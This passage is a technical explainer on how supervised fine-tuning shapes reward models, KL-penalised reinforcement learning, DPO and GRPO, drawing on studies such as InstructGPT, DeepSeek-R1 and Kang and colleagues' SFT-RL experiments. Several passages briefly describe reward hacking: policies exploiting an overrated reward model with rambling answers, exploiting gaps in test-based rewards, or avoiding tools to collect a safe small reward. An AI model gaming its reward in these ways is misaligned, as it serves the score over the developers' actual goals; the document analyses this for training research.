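| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat model | 83.2 | 72.8 |

Starting from the SFT model was better than starting from the base model in both studies, by 11.3 points in Ahrabian and colleagues' and 3.3 in Malik and colleagues'. The gains may differ partly because of the amount of comparison data. Ahrabian and colleagues made one pass over a small dataset, while Malik and colleagues used about 350,000 comparisons and reported the best of several training settings. With more comparisons, the reward model can learn more of what it would otherwise inherit from SFT. InstructGPT's reward model also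 had a lot of data, with rankings for about 33,000 prompts. This explanation is uncertain because the two tests also differ.

The gains were largest where one would expect demonstrations to help. In the first study, scores rose by 20 points on safety questions and 17 on difficult chat questions, but hardly changed on easy chat questions. In the second, scores rose by 7 points on safety and fell by 3 on mathematics. The safety gains may arise because SFT data often include refusals of harmful requests, which are rare in this form in a base model's training data.

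The studies disagree about whether the training stages after SFT help. Ahrabian and colleagues found that direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning made the weights a worse starting point for a reward model, while Malik and colleagues found a gain of half a point. The choice of model family can matter about as much as SFT. In Ahrabian and colleagues' study, some Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models beat Llama models of similar size by up to 14%, compared with a gain of 15.5% from SFT.

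### Whether the reward model and the policy should share an origin

A reward model with a better benchmark score doesn't necessarily produce a better policy. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the Tulu 3 SFT model by reinforcement learning. The policy initially averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similar results, close to the 60.3 of Tulu 3 after direct preference optimisation. A reward model started from base weights, with a score of 64.9, falls within that range. This may be why Ouyang and colleagues saw little difference between the starting weights they compared.

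The exceptions were reward models that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They had some of the highest benchmark scores but often failed to improve the Tulu policy at all, and changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't help. Tulu 3 and Llama Instruct come from the same base model, so sharing a base model with the policy wasn't enough. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

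A mismatch in origin hurt results, and so did training the reward model on different prompts from those used in reinforcement learning.

Reward-model scores were much more useful for choosing among the SFT model's own answers. Malik and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt from the Tulu SFT model and kept the one with the highest score. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. This kind of selection stays close to the SFT model. Stiennon and colleagues give the KL divergence for the best of $N$ answers as

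$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which is only 1.84 for 16 answers. Reinforcement learning can move much further and find answers that the reward model overrates. That could explain why a mismatch causes trouble only in reinforcement learning, but it doesn't explain why a shared SFT model would prevent it.

Some evidence also suggests that the policy and reward model don't need a shared origin. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports results for a Llama 3.1 8B Instruct policy trained with reward models from several families. The policy's AlpacaEval score rose from 23.7 to 50.0 with a reward model built on Llama, 48.6 with one built on InternLM2 and 50.6 with one built on Gemma. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the Llama reward model lowered the score from 42.3 to 39.8, while the smaller InternLM2 model raised it to 45.3.

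Those reward models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of origin, but it does show that an outside reward model can work well. InstructGPT is another example. Ouyang and colleagues used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, up to 175 billion parameters, so the largest policy and its reward model can't have started from the same weights. A developer's own SFT model is still a sensible default, and an outside reward model needs to be tested in reinforcement learning, whatever its benchmark score.

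### Which answers people compare

Even a reward model that isn't initialized from the SFT model usually depends on it for data. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between 4 and 9 answers to each prompt. The answers came from SFT models and, in some cases, from policies already trained by reinforcement learning. A ranking of 4 answers yields 6 pairs, and a ranking of 9 yields 36, with each answer appearing in 8 of the 36.

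Pairs of answers to the same prompt are closely related, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. Each answer then needed only one forward pass, instead of one for every pair it was in.

SFT answers are useful for comparison because they nearly all attempt the task but vary in quality. Comparing a base model's outputs would mostly teach the reward model that an answer is better than a list of further questions. People find comparisons harder when the answers are alike. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time when comparing a supervised model's summary with a human one, but only about 65% when both summaries came from the same reinforcement learning policy.

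This source of data also limits where the reward model is reliable. Suppose the SFT model's answers are 20 to 60 words long, and within this range people prefer longer ones because they leave less out. A reward model that adds 0.05 points per word would predict these choices well. It would also give a rambling 500-word answer 22 points more than a 60-word one. The SFT model almost never writes such an answer, so no comparison corrects the mistake, but reinforcement learning would soon train the model to write long answers for the higher score.

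Stiennon and colleagues observed this kind of failure when they trained several policies against one reward model, each with a weaker penalty than the last for departing from the SFT model. They asked people to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. As the penalty weakened, the summaries improved at first, then got worse, while the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

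That was the third of four successive reward models, each trained on all the comparisons collected so far. Adding up the counts that Stiennon and colleagues list for each one shows how the data changed:

| Reward model | Comparisons | With an answer from a reinforcement learning policy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,790 | 0 | 0% |
| Second | 41,914 | 0 | 0% |
| Third | 47,145 | 2,599 | 6% |
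| Fourth | 64,709 | 14,680 | 23% |

The third reward model's training data included only one reinforcement learning policy, with a KL divergence of 1.8 from its SFT model. One of the policies in the test that exposed the failure had a divergence of 250. For the fourth reward model, the researchers added more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from two policies with divergences of 9.4 and 19.0. The final policy of the same size had a divergence of 18.0, so by then the training data included a policy about as far from the SFT model.

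This is the reason to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Stiennon and colleagues had no systematic plan for which policies to sample, though, and they also improved the training settings and cleaned the data between reward models, so their results can't show how much the new comparisons helped.

### A zero point from the demonstrations

The comparison loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave the loss unchanged. The zero point of a newly trained reward model is therefore arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a constant so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged a score of 0, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same with the summaries written by Reddit users.

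This makes the scores easier to interpret. An answer that scores 1 has a predicted 0.73 probability of beating an answer to the same prompt that scores 0. People preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' smaller reinforcement learning policy to the human-written ones 61% of the time, so a good policy can score well above 0, the level set by the demonstrations.

But a single constant can't make scores comparable between prompts. Labelers only compare answers to the same prompt, so the loss also wouldn't change if every answer to one prompt gained 3 points and every answer to another lost 3. An answer that scores −0.5 may still be better than the demonstration for its prompt.

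The shift also has little effect on reinforcement learning. If every reward increases by a constant $c$, the extra term in the average gradient is

$$c \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x) = c\,\nabla \sum_y p(y \mid x) = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The zero point matters when a developer mixes in fixed scores, such as −1 for an answer that reaches the length limit. That is a penalty if typical answers score about 0, but a bonus if they score about −5.

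### Rewards from a program or a prompted model

When a program gives the reward, such as by running tests on code, there is no reward model to initialise. Nobody has to compare answers, and the tests work the same way however far the policy has moved from the SFT model, although the policy may still learn to exploit gaps in them. The reward also has a natural zero, for example when a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0.

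Some methods set a separate zero point for each prompt by sampling a group of answers and subtracting the group's average reward. If two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25, so the passing answers count as +0.75 and the others as −0.25. Subtracting the average also cancels any constant added to the reward of every answer to the same prompt, so it would solve a trained reward model's problem of comparing prompts.

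A developer can also prompt an existing language model to grade answers against written criteria. The developer can then change the criteria by editing the text instead of collecting new comparisons. In Malik and colleagues' 2025 tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 as a prompted judge, while the best trained reward model scored 84.1. On mathematics, Gemini scored higher, with 89.8 against 77.6. These scores are for fixed sets of answers, so they don't measure how reliable a prompted judge stays when a policy trains against it.

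Without a reward model, developers also lose a starting point for the value function, the network that predicts how much reward the policy will get. Ouyang et al. and Stiennon et al. both initialised the value function with the reward model's weights. Methods that replace its predictions with the average reward of a group of responses don't need this network.

The SFT model still determines which answers the program or judge scores at the start of reinforcement learning. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a Llama chat model to write formal models of business processes, using a reward function the researchers designed. Without SFT on this task, the model's syntax score settled at 0.664 after reinforcement learning, 0.262 lower than with SFT. The researchers explain that the answers in each group were about equally poor,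 so ranking them gave the policy little more than noise to learn from.

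## What the SFT model gives to reinforcement learning

The SFT model has two roles in reinforcement learning. It is the initial policy, so it generates the first answers that are rewarded, and training then updates its weights. A second copy, with frozen weights, is the reference model, and training penalizes the policy for departing from it. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) describe both roles, calling their SFT model the one that the others are "initialized and regularized to".

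### The penalty in InstructGPT

Let $p$ be the policy, $p_{\text{SFT}}$ the reference model and $r$ the reward model's score. The policy samples an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and training maximises the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, and InstructGPT used 0.02. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence of the policy from the SFT model.

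The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so the program can apply the penalty token by token, even though the reward arrives only at the end. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.90 and the SFT model gives it 0.30, the log-ratio is 1.10 and the penalty is 0.022 points of reward. Over an answer of 100 tokens, each 1.5 times as likely under the policy as under the SFT model, the penalties add up to 0.81 points. On the reward model's scale, a one-point lead means that people would prefer that answer about 73% of the time.

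Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimisation of the reward model, where scores keep rising while people like the answers less. Munos and colleagues give two general reasons to stay near a reference policy. The model that judges the answers may be more accurate on answers like the reference policy's, since that policy may have produced the judging model's training data. The developer may also want to stay close to a policy already known to be safe.

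Despite the penalty, InstructGPT's scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation fell below GPT-3's during reinforcement learning. The penalty keeps the policy close to the SFT model only on the prompts used in training, and those came from customers, who seldom ask for the kind of task in these tests. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these drops by adding a third term to the objective, next-token prediction on pretraining text, with a weight of 27.8.

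A policy anchored to its SFT model can still become much better than that model. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73.4% of the time. In Munos and colleagues' summarisation experiment, a large language model judge preferred the conventionally trained reinforcement learning policy to its SFT model 99% of the time.

Munos and colleagues also tried the SFT model in a third role, as an opponent. Their method rewards a policy when a separate preference model, trained to compare pairs of answers, prefers the policy's answer to the opponent's. When the opponent was always the SFT model, the judge preferred the trained policy to the SFT model 94% of the time, but to the conventional policy only 15% of the time. When the opponent was mostly the current policy and partly the SFT model, the judge preferred the trained policy to the conventional one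 60% of the time. A fixed opponent probably stops being useful once the policy beats it almost every time.

### The best policy under the penalty

The objective has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $p_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

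$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Putting this into the objective cancels the SFT probabilities and leaves

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the policy equals $p^*$, so $p^*$ gives the highest value.

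Suppose the SFT model gives one answer with probability of about 0.70, a second with 0.30 and a third with one in a million. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 5, and β is 0.5.

| Answer | SFT probability | Reward | $e^{r/\beta}$ | Product | Share in the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 24% |
| Second | 0.30 | 1 | 7.39 | 2.22 | 75% |
| Third | 0.000001 | 5 | 22,026 | 0.022 | 0.7% |

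The third answer is by far the best, and the optimal policy raises its probability about 7,500-fold, but still gives it less than once in a hundred attempts. A policy that always gave it would receive a reward of 5 minus a penalty of 0.5 × 13.8 = 6.9, for a total of −1.9. The unchanged SFT model scores 0.30, and the optimal policy scores 0.54. The third answer would need a reward of about 7.4 to reach a probability of one half under the optimal policy.

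The penalty is useful if the third answer is a rambling text that the reward model overrated with a 5, but if it is a correct proof that the SFT model almost never finds, the penalty suppresses the answer the developer wants. The formula treats both cases the same because it contains only the reward and the SFT probability.

The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the same for answers with equal rewards, so in theory the optimal policy keeps them in the same proportions as the SFT model, which serves as the reference model. For example, if the reward depends only on whether a calculation is right, the demonstrations still influence whether the policy writes it out in clear English or in cryptic notes.

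With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, one point of reward multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{50}$ relative to the others, and an answer with a probability of one in a million needs only about 0.28 extra points to make up for its rarity. In the example, the third answer would get practically all of the probability. So the penalty alone doesn't explain why a policy trained with such a small β stays near its SFT model.

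Much of the explanation is probably that training never gets near the optimum. Ouyang and colleagues sampled 256,000 answers to about 31,000 prompts, about eight per prompt. An answer with a probability of one in a million would almost certainly not appear among eight samples, and an answer that never appears can't be rewarded. Training on other prompts can still raise its probability, since the model uses the same weights for every prompt. But a smaller β only weakens the penalty, so it doesn't solve the problem that a rare answer is unlikely to be sampled.

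### The same reference in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, which *Olmo 3* runs straight after SFT, uses the formula in reverse. It treats the policy as the optimum for some unknown reward and solves for that reward, which is the expression above: β times the log-ratio of the policy to the reference model, plus $\beta \log Z(x)$.

A reward model's loss uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels, which is fortunate because nobody could sum over all possible answers. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, for a preferred answer $y_w$ and another answer $y_l$:

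$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The reference model is usually the SFT model, which is also where the policy starts. So at the start both ratios are 1, the sigmoid gives 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. At the optimum in the table, the log-ratios are 0.92 for the second answer and −1.08 for the first. Multiplying their difference of 2.0 by a β of 0.5 gives 1, which is the difference between the two rewards. The sigmoid of 1 is 0.73, so the policy implies that people prefer the second answer 73% of the time.

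This procedure needs no new samples during training, so the policy doesn't have to find good answers by itself. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced it, reports results similar to or better than those of existing reinforcement learning methods, with almost no tuning. It leaves open how well the policy generalises to unfamiliar inputs compared with one trained on an explicit reward model.

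The loss constrains only the two answers it compares, which is one reason for concern. Suppose the policy's probabilities for them were 0.075 and 0.024 instead of 0.75 and 0.24, with the other 90% on answers that nobody had judged. The difference between the log-ratios would still be 2.0, so the loss would be the same. The conventional objective would penalize the policy for that 90%, because it computes the penalty on answers sampled from the policy.

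### Why the first policy must sometimes succeed

The policy can learn from a reward only if its answers earn different rewards. This is easiest to see in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), one of the methods that subtract the average reward of a group of answers. As Zhao, Xu and Li (2025) describe in *Reason-to-Recommend*, it normalises the rewards within each group. If the rewards in a group are $r_1$ to $r_G$, each answer's advantage is

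$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. The objective also limits the size of each update and subtracts a penalty for KL divergence from the reference model.

If all the answers in a group fail, every reward equals the mean and every numerator is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs typically add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The group then provides no signal about how to solve the task, and its only gradient comes from the KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards the reference model. The same is true if all the answers succeed, but then there is little left to learn.

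With 16 answers per prompt, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - (1-s)^{16}$, where $s$ is the success rate. A policy with a 0.1% success rate therefore has something to learn from on about 1.6% of prompts, compared with 81% for a policy with a 10% success rate. The weaker policy would need almost 1,700 answers per prompt to reach 81%.

A rare success does at least get a large advantage. If one answer in 16 is right, its advantage is 3.87, while the 15 wrong ones get −0.26 each. If eight are right, each of them gets only 1. A low average success rate also doesn't rule out progress, because success rates differ between prompts. An average of 0.1% may come from a few easy prompts on which the policy often succeeds, and training can begin with those and spread to harder ones.

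SFT can raise the success rate without making the model better at solving problems. If the grading program looks for the final answer after a certain marker, a model that solves the problem but omits the marker gets no reward. A few hundred demonstrations would teach the model to write the marker, while reinforcement learning could not teach this until the model wrote the marker by chance. Partial credit, such as a small reward for the right format, is another way to get different rewards within a group.

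### Runs with and without SFT

Researchers have tested this by running the same reinforcement learning from two starting points. In *PLAYER-1*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to play computer games from screenshots. Their SFT data were 6,044 recordings of people playing, about 16 hours in total, with reasoning added by another model. They then ran reinforcement learning in sixteen simple games built for the purpose and tested the model in Minecraft, which was not among them.

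| Minecraft success | At the start | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| With SFT | 17.67% | 51.67% |
| Without SFT | 12.67% | 16.67% |

The model with SFT started only 5 points ahead but led by 35 points after 100 steps. In the paper's larger test, with eight attempts at each of 300 tasks, SFT alone raised success from 9.21% to 10.54%, a difference small enough to be noise. A developer who judged the SFT stage by its own success rate might have dropped it and lost most of the later gain.

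This is probably because the demonstrations taught the model which actions to try. The starting model could already use a computer, but that mostly involves clicking on visible targets and typing. Games also require holding a key down, turning the camera, and doing several things at once, such as aiming while firing. The SFT model combined inputs in 64.7% of its turns in the training games before reinforcement learning and in 93.2% after 100 steps of it, although no reward was given specifically for combining inputs. If the model had rarely combined inputs at the start, training would have had few chances to reinforce this.

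This experiment used PPO, the older algorithm behind InstructGPT, rather than GRPO, and it gave rewards at every step of a game, so groups in which every answer fails can't directly explain the result. The gap between the two starting points is more reliable than the exact percentages, because scores were lower on the larger test (38.33% for the finished model after 200 steps) than in the learning curves.

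In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to choose the least powerful tool that can do a job, such as one that reads a calendar instead of one with access to a whole workspace. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 on 1,994 demonstrations, then used GRPO with groups of eight answers and a frozen copy of the SFT model as the reference. The reward rose steadily to near its maximum with SFT, but without it the reward quickly collapsed to about zero and stayed there.

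The researchers suspect that the model without SFT couldn't produce valid tool calls or sustain a task over several turns, so failed attempts dominated the training. This is plausible but untested, and their reward function suggests another explanation. The reward is 1 for finishing with ordinary tools, −1 for turning to a powerful tool too early, and 0.1 for most other outcomes, with small adjustments for length and efficiency. A policy that stopped using tools would avoid the −1 and receive about 0.1 every time. Once all eight answers in a group did this, their rewards would differ too little to provide much training signal. The policy may therefore have learned to avoid tools, rather than failing to learn. SFT would help in that case too, because an agent that often finishes the task produces higher-reward attempts for training to reinforce.

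In Zhao and colleagues' study, reinforcement learning without SFT seems to have made the model worse at picking the film a user liked out of 20 candidates. The model ranked the right film first 40.4% of the time after both stages, but only 15.6% after reinforcement learning alone. The untrained model scored 18.6% or 23.0%, depending on the prompt. The comparison between the two trained models isn't quite fair, because the SFT stage made ten passes over 500 examples while reinforcement learning made one pass over another 500, so the model without SFT had far less training. But less training doesn't explain why that model scored below the untrained one.

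None of these experiments started from a true base model. Yang and colleagues used a released reasoning model, though they call it a raw pretrained model, and Zhao and colleagues used a Llama model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. The model that learned to write business process models, which also did worse without SFT, was a Llama chat model. "Without SFT" in these studies therefore means without demonstrations of the new task. The studies show that general SFT may not be enough when a task needs unfamiliar formats or actions, but not what happens with no SFT at all.

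### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

The best-known attempt to do without SFT comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, September 2025) presents two reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, while DeepSeek-R1 had some SFT first.

DeepSeek trained the model with GRPO. A correct solution to a mathematics or coding problem earned a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports the company's claim that the model developed its own strategies this way, such as checking its work, without following tactics that people prescribed. This is the main argument for leaving SFT out. Demonstrations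 show one way to solve a problem, and a policy that starts from them and is penalized for moving away from them may never try a better one.

R1-Zero's success rate on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to AI Paper Delta's summary of the paper. If every problem had the initial success rate of 15.6%, a group of 16 answers would include at least one success 93% of the time. In reality, success rates vary widely between problems, and the competition was used for testing rather than training, but the base model evidently solved enough problems for GRPO to work. The first policy must still succeed sometimes, and R1-Zero shows that a strong base model can do so without demonstrations.

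The game-playing model, however, started from a similar success rate without SFT, 12.67%, and gained only 4 points. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since that model was trained on different games from the one in the test. Still, they suggest that a success rate alone isn't enough to tell whether SFT is needed. A solution to a mathematics problem is ordinary text, and pretraining data contain many worked examples, so the base model can already write that kind of answer. It would not have learned from web pages how to hold a key while turning a camera.

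DeepSeek nevertheless added SFT to R1's training. The January 2025 preprint *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's text was hard to read and mixed languages. To solve these problems and improve reasoning further, DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on a small set of "cold-start" demonstrations before reinforcement learning.

The reward addressed neither problem, since a correct solution earned 1 whether or not a person could follow it. By the formula for the optimum, training should then keep readable and unreadable correct solutions in the same proportions as in the reference model, and a base model is not especially likely to produce readable ones. In practice the policy may drift further, since a correctness reward never pushes it back towards clear writing. Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations of clear reasoning raises the proportion of readable solutions before reinforcement learning starts.

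The gain in mathematics was small by comparison. A Nature Asia press release gives scores of 77.9% for R1-Zero and 79.8% for R1, and notes that R1 still mixes languages at times. The 1.9-point gain can't all be credited to the cold-start demonstrations, because R1's training had four stages: SFT, reinforcement learning, more SFT and more reinforcement learning. *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, a study of R1's answers to medical exam questions, mentions about 800,000 synthesised samples in this process, presumably for the second SFT stage. So only the SFT before R1's first round of reinforcement learning was light.

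### SFT in open models from 2026

The 2026 reports on open models discussed earlier don't suggest that R1-Zero led developers to shrink or drop the SFT stage. Rufus-Air used millions of SFT examples, Nemotron 3 Super had two SFT stages, and Solar Open's developers followed a pattern closer to R1's, with some early reinforcement learning that supplied more SFT data. These three reports are too few to establish what most laboratories do, but they make it hard to argue that the field as a whole has moved to light SFT.

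The size of the SFT stage is also an imperfect measure of how much a developer relies on it. A general-purpose model needs to hold conversations, call tools and refuse harmful requests, and no program can check many of these skills. Demonstrations cover them all in one stage, whereas each new reward takes work to design and can fail in its own way. DeepSeek could leave SFT out of R1-Zero partly because it trained the model on problems whose answers a program could check.

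The task-specific studies do use light SFT, with 500 examples for recommending films, 1,994 for choosing tools and 6,044 recordings for playing games. But each study started from a model that its developer had already trained to answer. A small set of demonstrations was enough because the model only had to learn a new format or a new kind of action.

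## Which SFT model makes a good start for reinforcement learning

Developers often have several SFT models to choose from before reinforcement learning, trained on different data or for different lengths of time. The model with the best benchmark score may not be the best start, because the score measures the answers a model usually gives, while reinforcement learning can also build on good answers that the model gives only occasionally. A model that rarely departs from its usual answers may score well and still have little left to learn from.

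### InstructGPT's two SFT recipes

For InstructGPT, OpenAI started reinforcement learning from SFT models trained for two passes over the demonstrations, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. It showed labelers different SFT models, trained for 16 passes, whose loss on unseen demonstrations had been rising since the first pass. OpenAI chose the 16-pass models by their reward-model scores, but for the two-pass models it looked for learning rates that gave a low loss on both unseen demonstrations and unseen pretraining text.

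OpenAI reports that the pretraining data helped the later reinforcement learning. It is harder to tell whether the shorter training also helped, because the recipes differ in several ways. For example, the two-pass recipe used about half the learning rate for the largest model.

The SFT model that InstructGPT beat in 73.4% of comparisons was presumably trained for 16 passes over the data, so that figure doesn't measure exactly how much reinforcement learning improved on the model it started from.

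### How long to fine-tune

*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) describes a simulated app in which an agent has to reach a given screen by clicking icons. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, for one to five passes over the training data, then ran the same reinforcement learning from each version. The one-pass model started with a lower reward than the others but learned faster and settled at the highest reward. The researchers think longer SFT gives the model fixed habits, so it tries fewer alternatives.

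The evidence is a set of training curves. The reward came from single clicks, with points for action type, position, icon and output format. A higher reward of this kind doesn't guarantee that the agent navigates new screens better.

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, found the opposite danger, stopping SFT too early. They used biographies of invented people so that no model could know the facts from pretraining. Some questions required facts the model had memorised in training, others required facts given in the prompt, and composite questions required both. For example, the prompt might name a company's new chief editor, and the question might ask for the occupation of the editor's business partner, which the model had to remember.

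They fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the two simple kinds of question, saved four checkpoints, and ran GRPO on composite questions starting from each checkpoint. The table adds $e^{-\text{loss}}$, the typical probability of a correct token implied by each training loss.

| SFT steps | Training loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Result after reinforcement learning |
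|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.64 | Poor on every kind of test question |
| 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.85 | Much better |
| 3,000 | 0.05 | 0.95 | Best |
| 4,000 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 | About the same as at 3,000 steps |

The model generalised well after reinforcement learning only once its SFT loss had fallen to about 0.16. Training until it had almost memorised the data did no harm.

These results are compatible if SFT first teaches the model what it needs and only later starts to restrict it. In the simulated app, the SFT data included every one-click connection between screens, so one pass may have taught the model enough, whereas Cheng and colleagues' model still lacked basic skills after 1,000 steps. One pass over one dataset isn't comparable to 1,000 steps on another, so developers can't copy a number of passes from either study.

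Long SFT may have done harm in one study and not in the other because their SFT data related differently to the later reinforcement learning. The app's SFT data showed the same kind of task as the reinforcement learning, so a model that became certain of those demonstrations had settled on a way of doing the task. Cheng and colleagues used SFT for the component skills and left their combination to reinforcement learning, so a model could be certain of each skill without having settled how to combine them. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

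Another of Cheng and colleagues' experiments fits it, though. They fine-tuned some models on a small share of the composite questions, so that these models scored about as well as the one trained on the component skills. After the same reinforcement learning, the component-skill model nearly doubled its scores, while the others hardly improved. The researchers attribute the difference to missing component skills, not to excessive certainty.

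The highest score before reinforcement learning was a poor guide to the best starting model here. The model fine-tuned on all the composite training data scored 90% on familiar question patterns but only 18% on questions with a type of relation absent from the training questions. The component-skill model scored 35% and 24%, which rose to 73% and 51% after GRPO on 12,800 composite questions. The model that scored 90% is still the better choice for a developer who needs only the familiar patterns.

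### High SFT scores that mislead

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested on a much larger scale whether a model's score after SFT predicts its score after reinforcement learning, using hundreds of models and more than a million GPU hours. They fine-tuned Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3 models on worked solutions to mathematics problems, then trained them with GRPO and averaged their scores over seven mathematics benchmarks. Among the Llama models in one comparison, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the final score.

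Repeating the same data was one cause of misleading SFT scores. The Mistral model's SFT score kept rising for up to four passes over the data, but its final score, after reinforcement learning, stopped improving after two. Eight passes took four times the computation of two and gave a better SFT score, but a visibly worse result after reinforcement learning.

Easy data had a similar effect. Models trained on the shortest solutions improved faster during SFT than models trained on a random selection, but performed clearly worse after reinforcement learning. According to Kang and colleagues, short solutions are closer to what the model would have written, so it learns them quickly without learning the harder kinds of reasoning. Many methods for selecting SFT data favour examples like these.

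The least SFT is not necessarily best. In most of their experiments, one pass over a set of examples did worse than two passes over half as many, both before and after reinforcement learning. A developer who avoids all repetition to prevent overfitting may therefore stop too early.

Qwen3-4B was an exception. More SFT examples raised its SFT score substantially but left its final score unchanged, and extra passes lowered the final score. Perhaps Qwen3's base model, like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, could already solve enough problems for reinforcement learning to work, so the demonstrations added little.

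### Predicting the result with pass@k

Trying every SFT model in reinforcement learning is slow, since a single run took up to five days in Kang and colleagues' experiments. They therefore looked for measurements of the SFT model that predict its score after reinforcement learning better than its average score beforehand does.

One is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. A program could estimate it by making $k$ attempts many times over, but it is more efficient to make $n$ attempts once, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of $k$ would include a correct one:

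$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of selections that contain only failures. For example, with one success in 16 attempts, pass@1 is 1/16 and pass@4 is 1/4. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

Two imaginary models show why this is informative. The first always solves half of the problems and never solves the others. The second has a 20% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. The first has the better pass@1, 50% against 20%, but its pass@16 is also 50%, while the second model's is $1 - 0.8^{16}$, or 97%. GRPO can't learn from the first model's answers, because those to any one problem are all right or all wrong. It can learn from about 97% of the second model's groups of 16, which contain both right and wrong answers.

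Kang and colleagues' other predictor is the loss on unseen demonstrations. They measured how closely each predictor's ranking of the SFT models matched their ranking after reinforcement learning, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

| What differed between the SFT models | Predictor | Llama 3 8B | Mistral NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Number of examples and passes | Loss on unseen demonstrations | 0.94 | 0.90 |
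| Number of examples and passes | pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | pass@1 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Choice of examples | pass@64 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The second comparison leaves out the loss because losses can't be compared between models trained on different kinds of solutions. A model trained on short solutions may predict long ones badly simply because it has learned a different style.

Labelers preferred InstructGPT's SFT models when they were trained past the point where the loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise, but that rise may still be a sign that later reinforcement learning will go worse. OpenAI's use of held-out losses to choose its starting points is consistent with this.

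The table tests the predictors only on mathematics and leaves out Qwen3, whose final scores were too similar to rank. It therefore doesn't show whether pass@64 would have helped with Qwen3, the model whose SFT scores were least informative. Measuring pass@64 also takes a lot of compute when answers are long, though much less than reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the SFT model's pass@k, even at large k. Cheng and colleagues gave their models up to 512 attempts per question. With SFT on the component skills, the model after reinforcement learning still did much better than the SFT model at 512 attempts. With SFT on composite questions, the SFT model had caught up with the reinforcement-learned model by 32 attempts.

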